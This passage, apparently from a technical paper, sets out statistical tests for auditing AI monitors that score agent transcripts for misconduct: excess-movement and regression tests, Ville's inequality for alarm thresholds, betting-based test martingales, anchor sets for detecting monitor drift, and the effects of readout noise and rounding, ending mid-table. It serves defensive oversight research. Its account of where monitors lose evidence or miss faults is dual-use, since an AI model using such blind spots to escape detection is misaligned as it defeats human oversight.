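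Individual forecasters can overreact while their average underreacts if they have different information. Suppose many people estimate a quantity that is zero on average. Each sees the true value plus private noise, and the noise has three times the variance of the quantity itself. Each person's best estimate is one quarter of what they see. If everyone reacts 50% too strongly, they use three eighths instead, and the regression slope for individuals is −1/3. Averaging the estimates cancels the private noise and leaves three eighths of the true value. The average should move much further than that because it combines everyone's information, so its slope is +5/3.

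The same could happen in a system that averages scores from several monitors that each read different evidence. An auditor who tested only the average might make every monitor more sensitive, although each one already overreacts. Letting the monitors see one another's evidence would be a better remedy. If all the monitors read the same prefix, private information cannot explain the difference.

The evidence about individual forecasters is mixed. Bordalo and colleagues found that individuals underreacted when forecasting unemployment and short-term interest rates. Fuhrer examined individual answers to two surveys of professional forecasters and one of consumers, and concluded that significant underreaction was the most robust pattern. Readout noise complicates the comparison, because an accidental rise in a forecast counts both as an upward revision and as an error in the opposite direction,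 which makes the regression slope more negative.

### Excess volatility in share prices

A forecast should vary less than the outcome it predicts. Shiller (1980), in *Do Stock Prices Move Too Much to be Justified by Subsequent Changes in Dividends?*, derived this limit from the principle that a good forecast is uncorrelated with its own error. Since the outcome is the forecast plus the error, their variances add:

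Var(outcome) = Var(forecast) + Var(error) ≥ Var(forecast)

Shiller treated a share price as a forecast of the present value of all future dividends. He compared a US share index from 1871 to 1979, adjusted for inflation and long-term growth, with the value investors would have calculated if they had known the later dividends. This value fluctuated much less than the actual index. Even in the Great Depression, dividends were well below trend for only a few years, too briefly to justify the fall in prices between 1929 and 1932. Stephen LeRoy and Richard Porter independently reached a similar conclusion about excess volatility.

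Flavin (1983), in *Excess Volatility in the Financial Markets*, showed that the method was biased towards finding excess volatility in small samples. The value based on later dividends or, for bonds, later interest rates is a long moving average, so it changes slowly and a few decades of data may cover too little of its range. Measuring variation around the sample average then understates the variance of this value more than that of the actual price. Flavin demonstrated the bias by calculating the results for 25 years of quarterly data from a hypothetical efficient bond market. After she corrected for the bias, much of the evidence of excess volatility in real bond markets disappeared.

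Gilles and LeRoy (1991), in *Econometric Aspects of the Variance-Bounds Tests*, later judged that the statistical significance of the first results was either marginal or impossible to assess. LeRoy and Steigerwald (1995), in *Volatility*, explain that researchers still can't work out how often an efficient market would fail the test by chance, because the variance of an efficient price depends on how much investors know about future dividends, which the theory does not specify.

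The same problem makes the limit a weak test of monitors. If one transcript in ten is bad, the variance of the true labels is 0.09. The variance of a coherent monitor's scores can be anywhere from zero, if the monitor learns nothing, to 0.09, if it learns the truth. After one chunk in the 0.10 example, the overreacting monitor's scores have a variance of 0.077, about five times the correct 0.015 but still within the limit. Regressing the error on the score detects the fault, with a slope of −0.56. LeRoy and Steigerwald likewise prefer tests of whether current information predicts errors, which they call orthogonality tests.

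Researchers later found evidence against efficient prices in returns too. LeRoy and Steigerwald describe studies in which the average return over three to five years predicted about 35% of the variation in the following period's return. The relationship was negative, as it would be if investors overreacted and prices later recovered. Other researchers argued that much of this evidence depended on data from the 1930s.

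### Scores near zero hardly move

Many standard tests assume that changes have the same variance at every step. Suspicion scores violate this assumption because they usually change much less near 0 or 1 than in the middle. Once a monitor is nearly certain, it may produce dozens of tiny changes that count as observations but add almost no evidence.

Suppose a batch has 10,000 changes, of which about 500, grouped together, are equally likely to be +0.10 or −0.10, and the rest are zero. A test that assumes equal variance gives the correlation between successive changes a standard error of about 1/√10,000, or 0.01, and so uses a cutoff of about 0.02. But only the 500 nonzero changes affect the correlation, so its true standard error is about 1/√500, or 0.045, and the test wrongly rejects coherence roughly two thirds of the time.

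Combining several lags makes this worse. The Ljung–Box test checks whether any of the last K changes predict the current one, using

Q = n(n + 2) × [ρ₁²/(n − 1) + … + ρ_K²/(n − K)],

where n is the number of changes and ρ_k is the correlation between changes k steps apart. In the example, each squared correlation is about 20 times as large as the test expects. With five lags, the test would reject about 99% of coherent batches. In the simulations of coherent beliefs by Augenblick and Rabin described earlier, it rejected every batch.

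The regression needs standard errors that allow the variance to change. Changes within a transcript may also be related in other ways, so clustering the errors by transcript is safer. Augenblick and Rabin's corrected regression on the last change had a false alarm rate close to 5% in most settings, but 37% with ten streams and signals that were right 95% of the time. Adding lags reduced its power. With 100 streams, it detected entrenchment (α = 1.2) 87% of the time using one lag, 51% using two and 4% using five.

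Variance ratio tests can also allow for unequal variance. *The Size and Power of the Variance Ratio Test in Finite Samples* (Lo and MacKinlay, 1988) reports simulations in which the variance ratio test was more reliable with unequal variance than the Box–Pierce test, a close relative of Ljung–Box, or the Dickey–Fuller test, which checks whether a series returns to a fixed level.

Correcting the standard errors doesn't solve the problem of too little movement. Most standard tests give the same result if every change is a hundred times smaller, but a coherent score with a small chance of one large jump can very often change by tiny amounts. The minimum total movement of 3 recommended for the excess-movement test is a sensible requirement here too.

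### A score that jumps and falls back

Suppose a monitor's suspicion score normally stays at 0.10. An unusual command raises it to 0.40, and each quiet chunk afterwards halves the score's distance from 0.10. Over the next five chunks, the score falls to 0.25, 0.175, 0.138, 0.119 and 0.109. Nothing in those chunks explains the command, so the score falls only because the monitor is forgetting it.

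If the score starts at 0.10 and the transcript contains one jump, the excess-movement test detects the fault because the score moves a lot but ends with almost the same uncertainty. If the developers instead save only what happens after an alarm, the score in a saved record might start at 0.40, fall through five quiet chunks, jump back to 0.40 and fall through five more. Starting the record at an alarm does not bias the test, since the alarm depends only on earlier scores.

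In this record, the jump has an excess movement of +0.227. Each decline has an excess movement of −0.113 because it moves the score away from 0.5. The total is only 0.002, so the test does not detect the fault, no matter how many such records the auditor collects.

The auditor can find it by using π_t − 0.10 as the instrument. Augenblick and Rabin suggest this kind of instrument for beliefs that return to a level the researcher already knows. The table sums up the results for both kinds of record.

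| Record | Total change in score | Excess movement | Sum of (π_t − 0.10) × next change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full transcript: starts at 0.10, one jump, five quiet chunks | +0.009 | +0.127 | −0.060 |
| Saved from alarm: starts at 0.40, five quiet chunks, one jump, five quiet chunks | −0.291 | +0.002 | −0.117 |

The total change shows a fall in the saved record but almost none in the full transcript. The excess-movement test shows an effect in the full transcript but almost none in the saved record. With 0.10 as the reversion point, the sum is clearly negative in both. Dividing it by the total of (π_t − 0.10)² gives the slope of a regression without an intercept, which is −0.50 for the full transcript and −0.49 for the saved record. Both are close to the true rate at which the monitor forgets.

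Regressing each change on the previous one works less well. In the saved record, the slope is only −0.11 because the long declines, in which each fall follows another, partly offset the reversal after the jump.

The auditor needs to choose the reversion point without using the transcripts in the test, for example by taking the monitor's usual score during quiet stretches of a separate batch. A regression with an intercept avoids this choice but estimates a different level. In the saved record, the predicted change is zero at a score of 0.17, not 0.10, because the fitted line averages the jumps with the declines.

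A falling score can be correct, as it can on clean transcripts. If bad agents usually run several unusual commands, each quiet chunk is evidence of innocence. The auditor therefore has to include every chunk that follows a high score, not only the quiet ones, so that any rises can balance the falls.

The next table shows which faults each instrument can detect. The signs describe how the instrument relates to the next change, except in the last row, where they describe how the latest revision relates to the final error, Y − π_t.

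| Instrument | Negative result suggests | Positive result suggests | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Constant | Scores drift down | Scores drift up | Opposite errors at high and low scores |
| Chunk number | Drift becomes more downward later | Drift becomes more upward later | The same drift at every chunk |
| π_t − 0.5 | Overreaction or base-rate neglect | Underreaction or entrenchment | Errors in a change that starts at 0.5; some returns to a low baseline |
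| π_t − known baseline | Return to that baseline, often from forgetting | Movement away from that baseline | Drift that does not depend on the score |
| Last change | Overreaction followed by quick correction | Anchoring to the old score | Slow reversals |
| Latest revision, tested against the final error | Overreaction | Underreaction or anchoring | Overreaction by individual monitors, if the auditor tests only their average |

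## Alarm thresholds and tests that run while the monitor works

The regression tests above require the auditor to fix the sample size in advance. But a monitor in use keeps producing scores, an alarm goes off the first time a score crosses a threshold, and an auditor may want to step in as soon as something looks wrong. Jean Ville's 1939 inequality applies to both the alarm and the audit.

### How often a coherent score can reach a threshold

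Ville's inequality applies to any martingale that is never negative. For a suspicion score and a threshold c above the starting score,

P(the score ever reaches c) ≤ π_0 / c.

If suspicion starts at 0.01 and the alarm goes off at 0.50, at most 2% of transcripts should set it off. For 10,000 transcripts, that means at most 200 alarms on average, regardless of how many chunks the monitor reads each transcript in.

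If each transcript's score is held at the value it has when it first reaches 0.50, the average score stays at 0.01, as it does when transcripts end early. Every transcript that reached the threshold then has a score of at least 0.50, and no score is below zero, so the average would be above 0.01 if more than 2% of transcripts had reached 0.50.

At least half of the flagged transcripts must also be bad, since each had a score of at least 0.50 when the alarm went off. The monitor should therefore raise at most 100 false alarms. This second limit holds only if the score is the correct probability of misconduct, not merely coherent. The earlier monitor, which mistakes server maintenance for misconduct, would stay within the limit on the number of alarms but flag the wrong transcripts.

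An auditor can use the first limit as a quick test if the share of bad transcripts matches the starting score. If the transcripts are independent, the number of alarms has a standard deviation of about 14 when its average is 200. A count of 250 is therefore strong evidence that the score is incoherent, but a count of 180 is inconclusive because a coherent monitor may raise far fewer alarms than the limit allows. For example, a coherent monitor whose scores jump straight to 0.90 can raise only about 111.

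A monitor can be calibrated at each step and still lack this protection. In the example where suspicion starts at 0.10, a coherent score eventually reaches 0.308 in 32.5% of transcripts, exactly the limit of 0.10/0.308, and 30.8% of those transcripts are bad. The monitor that scores only the latest chunk is also calibrated at each step, but its score is 0.308 whenever a warning sign appears. After ten chunks, it has reached 0.308 in 90% of transcripts, and only 11% of those are bad.

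The same argument works when a monitor divides probability among several suspects. *Using Prediction Market Data to Illustrate Undergraduate Probability* (Aldous, 2013) applies it to elections. If every candidate's chance of winning starts below b, the expected number of candidates whose chance ever exceeds b is 1/b. Suppose a monitor knows that one of ten agents leaked a file and starts by giving each a probability of 0.10. On average, up to four agents will reach a probability of at least 0.25 at some point, and up to three of them will be innocent.

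### High scores on harmless transcripts

A harmless transcript that once scored 0.90 looks like a serious error, but a coherent monitor should produce a few of them. Pipping-Gamón and Wyner (2026), in *Extreme-Path Benchmarks for Sequential Probability Forecasts*, calculate how many. At most π_0/x of all transcripts reach a score of x, and at most 1 − x of those are good. Dividing by the share of good transcripts gives

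P(score ever reaches x | good) ≤ π_0/(1 − π_0) × (1 − x)/x.

The two sides are equal if the score moves without jumps. Up to 1.2% of good transcripts can reach 0.90 if the monitor starts at 0.10, and up to about 0.1% can if it starts at 0.01.

Pipping-Gamón and Wyner tested the win probabilities that the broadcaster ESPN publishes during American football and basketball games. If the forecasts are coherent, the eventual loser of an evenly matched game should reach a 90% chance of winning in at most 11% of such games. For each game, they calculated how unusual the loser's highest probability was. Peaks that should occur in at most 5% of games occurred in 4.6% of 1,832 football games and 7.0% of 8,261 basketball games. They found no clear departure from coherence in football but rejected coherence for basketball. The basketball forecasts may react too strongly to events, although rounding,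 smoothing or delays in the published figures could also have caused the result.

### Repeated swings

A coherent score also can't keep making large swings. Imagine a ticket that pays 1 if a transcript is bad, and a trader who can buy or sell it at a price equal to the current score. The trader buys whenever the score is 0.2 or lower and sells when it reaches 0.8. Each completed rise earns at least 0.6, and a ticket that the trader never sells loses at most 0.2. If the score is coherent, trading earns nothing on average, so

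0.6 × expected number of rises ≤ 0.2.

The expected number of rises from 0.2 to 0.8 is therefore at most one third per transcript, however long the transcript. The limit is looser when the levels are closer together, and is 4.5 for rises from 0.45 to 0.55. *Indefinitely Oscillating Martingales* (2014) proves that some martingales have a guaranteed chance of crossing ever narrower bands any number of times, so small swings provide little evidence about coherence.

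Repeated large swings can expose a fault in a single transcript. A coherent score that starts at 0.10 has at most a 1/8 chance of reaching 0.8. If it does, the chance that it then falls back to 0.2 is at most 1/4, by Ville's inequality applied to 1 − π, and the chance that it then returns to 0.8 is also at most 1/4. The chance of all three moves is therefore at most 1/128. If each move is a single jump, the total movement is 1.21, which is below the 5% cutoff of 1.64 that Augenblick and Rabin give for one transcript. Counting swings can therefore reveal incoherence that total movement misses, but the auditor has to choose the two levels before looking at the scores.

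### Betting against the monitor

If auditors watching a monitor repeat an ordinary test whenever new data arrive and stop at the first significant result, each repetition adds another chance of a false alarm. In *Valid sequential inference on probability forecast performance*, Henzi and Ziegel (2021) simulated 600 pairs of forecasts and tested them at the 5% level after 150, 300, 450 and 600 pairs. This procedure rejected a true hypothesis 12% of the time.

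Testing by betting avoids this problem. An imaginary bettor starts with a wealth of 1 and bets on each change in the score:

new wealth = old wealth × (1 + stake × change in score).

The bettor chooses a positive stake to bet that the score will rise, or a negative one to bet that it will fall. The choice can depend on anything in the prefix but must be made before the bettor sees the next score. The stake therefore plays the same role as the instrument in a regression test.

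If the score is coherent, the expected change is zero, so expected wealth stays at 1 whatever the betting strategy. Aldous calls this the "conservation of fairness". Wealth is then a martingale, and by Ville's inequality the chance that it ever reaches 20 is at most 1/20. An auditor who sees a wealth of 20 can reject coherence at the 5% level immediately, even if they had not planned to stop then. Statisticians call such a process a test martingale, which *Test Martingales, Bayes Factors and p-Values* (2009) defines as a martingale that is never negative and has an expected starting value of 1.

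In the earlier transcript, the score goes from 0.10 to 0.30, 0.15, 0.40 and 0.20. A bettor who expects reversals makes no bet on the first change, then bets each time, with a stake of 1, that the score will move in the opposite direction from its previous change.

| Change in score | Bet | Multiplier | Wealth |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.10 to 0.30 | None | 1 | 1 |
| 0.30 to 0.15 | Fall | 1.15 | 1.15 |
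| 0.15 to 0.40 | Rise | 1.25 | 1.4375 |
| 0.40 to 0.20 | Fall | 1.20 | 1.725 |

The bettor wins all three bets, but a wealth of 1.725 is weak evidence against coherence. Six independent transcripts in total with the same pattern would raise it to 26.3, enough to reject coherence.

### Choosing the stakes

Wealth must never fall below zero, or Ville's inequality no longer applies. Since the next score could be anywhere from 0 to 1, the largest allowed stake on a rise is 1/π_t, and the largest on a fall is 1/(1 − π_t). When the score is 0.15, the bettor can stake up to about 6.7 on a rise, so a stake of 1 is cautious. Betting half the maximum each time would bring the wealth in the example to 2.37, and four such transcripts would be enough.

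Betting the maximum is dangerous because one bad result can reduce wealth to zero, and no later win can restore it. Henzi and Ziegel instead recommend choosing the stake that maximizes the expected logarithm of wealth, a strategy known as Kelly betting. To use it, the auditor has to specify what the true probability might be if the monitor is wrong.

This is easiest for bets on a transcript's true label. If the monitor reports π and the auditor thinks the correct probability is q, the best bet multiplies wealth by q/π when the transcript is bad and by (1 − q)/(1 − π) when it is good. For example, the monitor that scores only the latest chunk reports 0.308 when a warning sign follows a chunk without one. If the auditor suspects that the correct figure is 0.10, each bad transcript multiplies wealth by 0.325 and each good one multiplies it by 1.30. If that suspicion is right, wealth growing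 at the average rate reaches 20 after about 24 such transcripts.

The auditor often does not know what error to expect, but can set the stake from earlier results. *Who Drifted* (Li, 2026) divides the average past gain per unit staked by the average squared gain, then applies a cap. In the reversal example, the gains are 0.15, 0.25 and 0.20, so the next stake is 4.8. This is allowed, because the score is now 0.20 and the maximum stake on a rise is therefore 5. But the bettor would lose 96% of their wealth if the score fell to zero. With so few results, a much lower cap would be wise.

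*New procedures for testing whether stock price processes are martingales* (2009) also uses the numbers of earlier rises and falls to set each bet. It turns a continuous price into a series of coin tosses by waiting for the price to rise or fall by a chosen factor. If that factor is two, a martingale has a one-in-three chance of doubling before it halves. Suspicion scores often jump past such levels, so betting directly on their changes is simpler.

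Auditors can also divide the initial wealth among several strategies. Suppose half goes to a bettor who expects reversals and half to one who expects changes to continue. In the example, each transcript multiplies the second bettor's wealth by 0.51. The combined wealth reaches 20 after seven transcripts, only one more than before, and the test now covers both errors. Henzi and Ziegel tried a similar mixture of five alternatives in their simulations and detected inferior forecasts nearly as often as when they used the correct alternative.

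### Combining transcripts

An auditor can validly multiply the final wealths from separate transcripts if the transcripts are independent, or if the auditor bets on them one after another and each bet is fair given all the earlier results. If many agents react to the same event, their monitors' errors may be related, and multiplying would then count the same evidence many times. Averaging the final wealths is always valid but much weaker, since six transcripts that each end with a wealth of 1.725 still average 1.725.

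Checking several monitors separately also raises the chance of at least one false alarm. *Transport-Safe Evaluation of LLM Agents* (2026), which uses betting to audit judges of AI agents, divides the permitted error rate by the number of agents. By the same rule, an auditor who checks ten monitors and allows at most a 5% chance of any false rejection can reject a monitor only when the wealth from betting against it reaches 200. The paper limits its guarantee to one unchanged agent on independently drawn tasks, so it doesn't cover clusters of related tasks or an agent that developers update during the test.

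Bets on labels may also take weeks to settle, because investigators must first decide whether a transcript is bad. Henzi and Ziegel dealt with a similar delay in rain forecasts issued several days ahead. When results arrive h periods late, they divide the forecasts into h series, multiply the bets' returns within each series and average the products. The test remains valid but is weaker. Bets on the monitor's next score avoid the delay because they settle as soon as it reads another chunk.

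Even without delays, betting usually needs more data than a test with a fixed sample size, because its result must be valid whenever the tester stops. However, Henzi and Ziegel found that betting and ordinary tests mostly led to the same conclusions about rain forecasts at four European airports.

One way to compare two monitors is to test whether one is at least as good as the other at every point in time, as Henzi and Ziegel do for forecasters. Choe and Ramdas (2021), in *Comparing Sequential Forecasters*, object that people rarely believe this about two unrelated forecasters, and that rejecting it shows only that the second was better at some point. They test which forecaster is better on average. Their method also gives a confidence sequence, a series of intervals that has, for example, a 95% chance of containing the true average difference at every step. In data on 25,165 baseball games,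 the intervals showed from about the 10,000th game onwards that betting odds were more accurate on average than forecasts from the website FiveThirtyEight.

An auditor choosing between two monitors should compare their averages. But coherence has to hold at every step, so a test of coherence should use the stricter kind of hypothesis. A confidence sequence is still useful afterwards because it shows how large the average error is.

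### Using a bet to decide whether a transcript is bad

Test martingales can also serve as alarms for individual transcripts. The hypothesis being tested is then that the transcript is good, so a large value is a reason to stop the agent, whereas in a coherence test it is a reason to repair the monitor.

The best statistic for such an alarm is the probability of the observed scores in a bad transcript divided by their probability in a good one. If the suspicion score is coherent and correct, this ratio equals the current odds divided by the starting odds. In the 0.10 example, a warning sign multiplies the ratio by 4 and the absence of a sign divides it by 4. In good transcripts, a sign appears 20% of the time, so on average the ratio is multiplied by 0.2 × 4 + 0.8 × 0.25 = 1. By Ville's inequality, at most 5% of good transcripts ever reach a ratio of 20.

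That ratio corresponds to a score of 0.69 if the monitor starts at 0.10, but only 0.17 if it starts at 0.01. In the second case, about 83% of the alarms that go off at exactly 0.17 are false, even though only 5% of good transcripts trigger an alarm. Developers need to decide whether to limit the share of good transcripts they interrupt or the share of alarms that are wrong.

Real scores may be neither coherent nor correct, so *E-valuator* (Sadhuka, Prinster and colleagues, 2025) estimates the ratio from past transcripts. The method is meant to stop agents that are going to fail at a task. A verifier scores the agent after each action, and a simple statistical model for each step estimates the chance of failure from all the scores so far. The ratio is the estimated odds of failure divided by the overall odds of failure.

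With the exact ratio, an alarm threshold of 20 would keep the false-alarm rate below 5%, but errors in estimating the ratio can push the rate higher. Sadhuka and colleagues instead set the threshold using a separate group of successful transcripts. They record the highest ratio in each and choose a threshold that will probably keep the false-alarm rate on future successful transcripts within the target. To be 95% sure that the rate is below 5%, they need at least 59 successful transcripts for this step. In their experiments, a few hundred transcripts were enough for the whole method.

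They tested the method on six sets of mathematics problems and general questions. The table shows results at a target false-alarm rate of 40% for HotpotQA, a set of questions that each require several pieces of information.

| Alarm rule | Successful transcripts flagged | Failed transcripts flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Raw score, with the target rate as the threshold | 60% | 84% |
| Estimated ratio, with a threshold from a variant of Ville's inequality | 41% | 84% |
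| Raw score, with a threshold from past transcripts | 12% | 36% |
| Estimated ratio, with a threshold from past transcripts (e-valuator) | 31% | 78% |

E-valuator caught the most failures among the rules that met the target. At a target rate of 30% on MATH, a set of competition problems, it stopped failing attempts after an average of 5.5 steps, compared with at least 6.8 for the other rules. The failures were mistakes rather than hidden misconduct, and Sadhuka and colleagues mention detecting harmful behaviour only as a possible future use.

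### When one threshold is enough

Schirmer and colleagues compared e-valuator with their single fixed threshold, which they set from labelled transcripts in two ways. The first keeps the false-alarm rate below the target on average over possible calibration sets. With 99 safe transcripts and a 5% target, it allows at most four false alarms among those transcripts. The second is stricter and keeps the rate below the target with high probability.

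The single threshold was competitive on mathematics problems and harmful conversations. Its stricter version caught about as many wrong answers in mathematics as e-valuator did. Both versions caught the most cases on FineHarm, a set of harmful exchanges, while e-valuator caught the most on conversations in which people tried to provoke harmful answers. The single threshold raised its correct alarms earlier on all these datasets, and on mathematics it raised them about halfway through the answer.

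Each method's average delay includes only the cases it caught, so a method that catches additional difficult cases near the end will look slower, even if it is just as fast on the others. This could explain part of e-valuator's delay on datasets where it caught more cases.

Coherence helps explain why a single threshold can be enough. If the score is coherent and correct, the ratio that e-valuator estimates depends only on the current score, so a threshold on the ratio is equivalent to a threshold on the score. Learning from the whole history of scores can help only if the current score omits useful information. The verifier's scores probably omitted such information on HotpotQA, where e-valuator caught 78% of failures and a single threshold caught 36%.

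In some experiments, the quality of the score mattered more than the choice of rule. On mathematics problems, Schirmer and colleagues replaced a trained verifier with the answering model's own token probabilities, which require no extra computation. At a false-alarm rate of about 30%, the share of wrong answers caught fell from over 90% to about 50%.

A single threshold can also limit the share of bad transcripts that the monitor misses, but this causes more false alarms. Sadhuka and colleagues point out that e-valuator can guarantee such a limit if developers swap the two hypotheses, although Schirmer and colleagues write that it cannot. Developers must choose which of the two errors the threshold limits, unless the score separates good and bad transcripts well enough to limit both.

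### When the monitor changes

All these thresholds are reliable only if the monitor and the transcripts stay similar to those in the calibration data. A company may update the model behind a monitor without notice, or users may start giving agents different work. Xie recommends change-point detection, which tracks a stream of scores and raises an alarm when they depart from an earlier pattern. After such an alarm, developers may have to replace the old calibration.

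A rise in average suspicion does not show whether the monitor or the agents have changed. Li separates these causes with an anchor set, a fixed collection of items that people have already labelled. The current monitor regularly rescores items from this set, and a bettor bets that the gap between its scores and the human labels has changed. The agents' new behaviour cannot affect these old items, so a persistent change in the gap must come from the monitor.

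Li tested this on judges that rate the quality of AI answers. The method detected a switch from one version of Google's Gemini to another in all 60 runs and never attributed it to the system under review. When the judge received a stricter prompt, the method identified the cause in 110 of 120 runs. By contrast, repeating an ordinary test on a moving window gave false alarms in 75% of streams where nothing had changed.

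For an AI monitor, the anchors could be complete transcripts with known labels. The auditor would need to have the monitor score them at the same intervals as live transcripts, because an update to the monitor could change how it reacts to individual chunks without changing its final scores. The anchor set should also include enough bad transcripts to show whether the monitor has become less sensitive.

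A bettor who bets for months may lose most of their wealth while the monitor is sound. If they have only 0.01 left when a fault appears, they need to multiply it by 2,000 to reach the alarm threshold of 20. Starting a new bettor with a wealth of 1 each week avoids this problem. Each bettor has at most a 5% chance of raising a false alarm, so a sound monitor should cause no more than one false alarm every 20 weeks on average.

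## Noise that makes a sound monitor look erratic

All the tests so far assume that the reported score is exactly what the monitor believes after reading a prefix. But a language model that scores the same prefix twice may report 0.12 and then 0.16. This random variation is called readout noise. An accidental rise in one reading usually disappears in the next, so it looks like overreaction in most tests, even if the monitor weighs all the evidence correctly.

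### Why one prefix gets different scores

Language models usually pick each word at random from a list of likely ones, so when a monitor reasons before it scores, its reasoning may cover different details each time. Yagubyan (2026), in *The Coin Flip Judge?*, had two small OpenAI models compare the same pairs of answers 50 times each. On average, 13.6% of a judge's verdicts on a pair differed from its most common verdict. Yagubyan chose answers of similar quality, so clearer cases should produce fewer reversals. Setting the temperature, which controls the randomness, to 0 should make a model always pick the most likely word. In the study, this reduced the inconsistency but didn't eliminate it, possibly because providers process requests in batches and computers round intermediate results.

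Rewording a prompt without changing its meaning also changed the majority verdict in a quarter of the cases Yagubyan tested. No simple rule for writing prompts seems to prevent this. *Prompt Lottery in LLM-as-a-Judge* (2026) compared 50 judge prompts on six features, such as whether they call the model an expert, and found that no feature consistently made different models agree more. *JudgeSense* (2026) warns that comparisons between two wordings also include the variation in a judge's answers to identical prompts. Auditors should therefore run each wording more than once before attributing a difference to the wording.

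Models also use some numbers much more often than others. Dai and Wang (2026), in *Beyond 0–100*, asked six models to answer questions and rate their confidence from 0 to 100. Each model's three most common numbers made up 78% to 92% of its ratings, and no model used more than 28 different numbers. This rounding can hide or exaggerate small changes in belief.

### How large the noise is

Fezzi (2026), in *Leakage, Recall and the Limits of Temporal Holdouts*, asked four current models six times for the probability that each of 150 cancer trials would run to completion. The median standard deviation was about 0.02 for every model, but DeepSeek V4.1 Flash switched between 0% and 100% on 21% of the trials, so a small median can hide very large errors. An automatic grader in *Explain Your Code* (2026) was also stable, with a standard deviation of 1.7 points when it graded the same exam transcripts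 five times.

Other systems vary more. The forecasting agent in *From Narrative to Auditable Forecasts* (2026) had an average standard deviation of about 0.04 over five runs, although this includes differences in how it investigated each question. The judge in *A Real-World Evaluation of LLM Medication Safety Reviews in NHS Primary Care* (2025) averaged 0.041, but its median standard deviation was zero because most cases got the same score every time. A minority of cases produced nearly all the noise.

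In *Open-Endedness Bench* (2026), the closest comparison to monitoring, a judge scored the same agent records twice. The average gap between the two scores ranged from 0.00 to 0.16 across ten measures and was typically about 0.09. If the errors follow a normal distribution, the typical gap implies a standard deviation of about 0.08 in each score. These measures are not probabilities of misconduct, so a monitor's noise could be larger or smaller.

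### Two biases that look like overreaction

Let p_t be the reported score, π_t the score without noise, and ε_t the random error:

p_t = π_t + ε_t

Assume that the error averages zero whatever the true score, has variance σ², and is independent from one reading to the next. The reported change is then

p_{t+1} − p_t = (π_{t+1} − π_t) + ε_{t+1} − ε_t.

The two errors add 2σ² to the expected squared change. Noise also lowers the measured uncertainty, p(1−p), by σ² on average at each end of the step, so the expected uncertainty reduction stays the same. Excess movement therefore rises by 2σ² per step, as Augenblick and Rabin show.

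Each reading adds to this bias. The table shows the expected ratio of movement to uncertainty reduction for a coherent monitor that starts at a fixed score of 0.10, makes several noisy readings, and ends with the true label.

| Standard deviation of noise | Excess per reading | Ratio with 10 readings | Ratio with 60 readings |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 0.0002 | 1.02 | 1.13 |
| 0.02 | 0.0008 | 1.09 | 1.53 |
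| 0.04 | 0.0032 | 1.36 | 3.13 |

A monitor that reads in smaller chunks therefore looks worse, even if its updating is just as good.

The table assumes constant noise. This overstates the problem for transcripts whose scores soon settle near 0 or 1, where there is less room for error. Augenblick and Rabin allowed for this when they added noise to their simulation of twenty signals. When 95% of readings of a belief of 0.5 fell within a band 0.10 wide, the ratio was 1.022. With a band 0.20 wide, it was 1.084.

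Augenblick and Rabin also calculated how much noise could explain the excess of 0.0137 per change among human forecasters. Setting 2σ² equal to 0.0137 gives a standard deviation of about 0.083. Because errors must be smaller near certainty, the standard deviation at a belief of 0.5 would have to be about 0.13. They considered such large reporting errors implausible for people, but *Open-Endedness Bench* suggests that 0.08 is possible for a language model judging agent records.

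The second bias affects the regression of the next change on the present score. The error ε_t raises the present score and lowers the next change, so a coherent monitor has an expected slope of

−σ² / (variance of π_t + σ²).

This bias is negative, and its size equals the share of the variance in reported scores that comes from noise. In *CFOs Meet LLMs* (2026), a language model made three forecasts for each of 6,075 survey responses, and about 96% of the variance came from differences between responses. If noise made up the remaining 4% of the variance in a coherent monitor's scores, the slope would be −0.04. The bias is larger if the true scores hardly differ. In the example that starts at 0.10, the true scores have a variance of 0.015 after one chunk, and noise with a standard deviation of 0.04 gives a slope of about −0.10.

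Noise also makes successive changes appear to reverse. When the true score stays constant, regressing each change on the previous one gives a slope of −0.5 from noise alone. A bettor on reversals would profit from this too and might reject a monitor whose only fault is noisy readings.

### Rounding to favoured numbers

Rounding differs from random noise because the error depends on the true score and may be identical every time. Augenblick and Rabin simulated its effect with the same twenty signals. Rounding to the nearest 1%, 2% or 5% left the ratio within 0.002 of 1, but rounding to the nearest 10% raised it to 1.094. When they kept the 5% rounding and varied signal strength, the ratio ranged from 0.986 to 1.050 with no clear pattern.

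Rounding may distort the scores of a monitor for rare misconduct more, because they lie near the bottom of the scale. In the 0.10 example, the score after one chunk should be 0.308 or 0.027. Rounding to the nearest 0.05 gives 0.30 and 0.05, which raises the average from 0.10 to 0.115. Rounding to the nearest 0.10 gives 0.30 and 0, which lowers the average to 0.078. The same monitor therefore appears to drift up or down depending on the increment it rounds to.

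A monitor that carries its rounded score forward can also lose evidence permanently. At a score of 0.10, a chunk with a likelihood ratio of 1.2 should raise the score to 0.118. A monitor that rounds to the nearest 0.05 reports 0.10 again and starts the next chunk from there. After ten such chunks it still reports 0.10, although the correct score is 0.41. A monitor that rereads the whole prefix can recover because it sees the earlier evidence again.

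A coarser scale can work better. Dai and Wang found that models' confidence distinguished their right answers from their wrong ones better on a scale from 0 to 20 than on one from 0 to 100. But the smallest nonzero suspicion a monitor can report on the 0-to-20 scale is 0.05, which is too high if the agents it monitors misbehave once in a thousand transcripts.

### Five models choosing experiments

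In *LLM sequential decision making under uncertainty in biochemical domains*, published in September 2026, Akke and colleagues corrected for random noise. They asked five language models, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, to find the best option in seven existing collections of experimental results. The tasks included improving proteins, choosing conditions for chemical reactions and designing catalysts. In each of ten rounds, a model proposed a few experiments and then saw their results.

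Akke and colleagues used three versions of the prompt to test whether the models relied on what they already knew. One gave the real chemical names, another used generic labels but generally kept the chemical properties, and the third disguised the task with unrelated words such as types of car and tree. A smaller model, GPT-5-mini, read each model's written reasoning and estimated how likely that model thought each ingredient or setting was to be part of the best combination. The researchers also estimated beliefs from the experiments the models chose, but left the catalyst task out of this analysis because its options were hard to express as separate beliefs.

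The estimates are noisy, so Akke and colleagues corrected the slope by using the previous score as an instrument:

corrected slope = Cov(next change, previous score) / Cov(present score, previous score).

The previous score usually resembles the present one, but its random error appears in neither the present score nor the next one. That error therefore can't create a false relationship between the previous score and the next change. The regression in *Martingale Score* doesn't include this correction.

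Each reading ends one change and begins the next, so its error enters the two changes with opposite signs. For a coherent belief, the expected product of successive reported changes is therefore −σ². To correct excess movement, they multiplied the average product by −2 to estimate 2σ², then subtracted this estimate from the excess. If the estimate was negative, they subtracted nothing.

They checked both corrections on a simulated agent that followed Bayes' rule exactly, with random noise added to its reported beliefs. They set the noise so that the estimated correction matched the one for the language models.

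| Measure | Uncorrected | Predicted from noise | Corrected |
|---|---|---|---|
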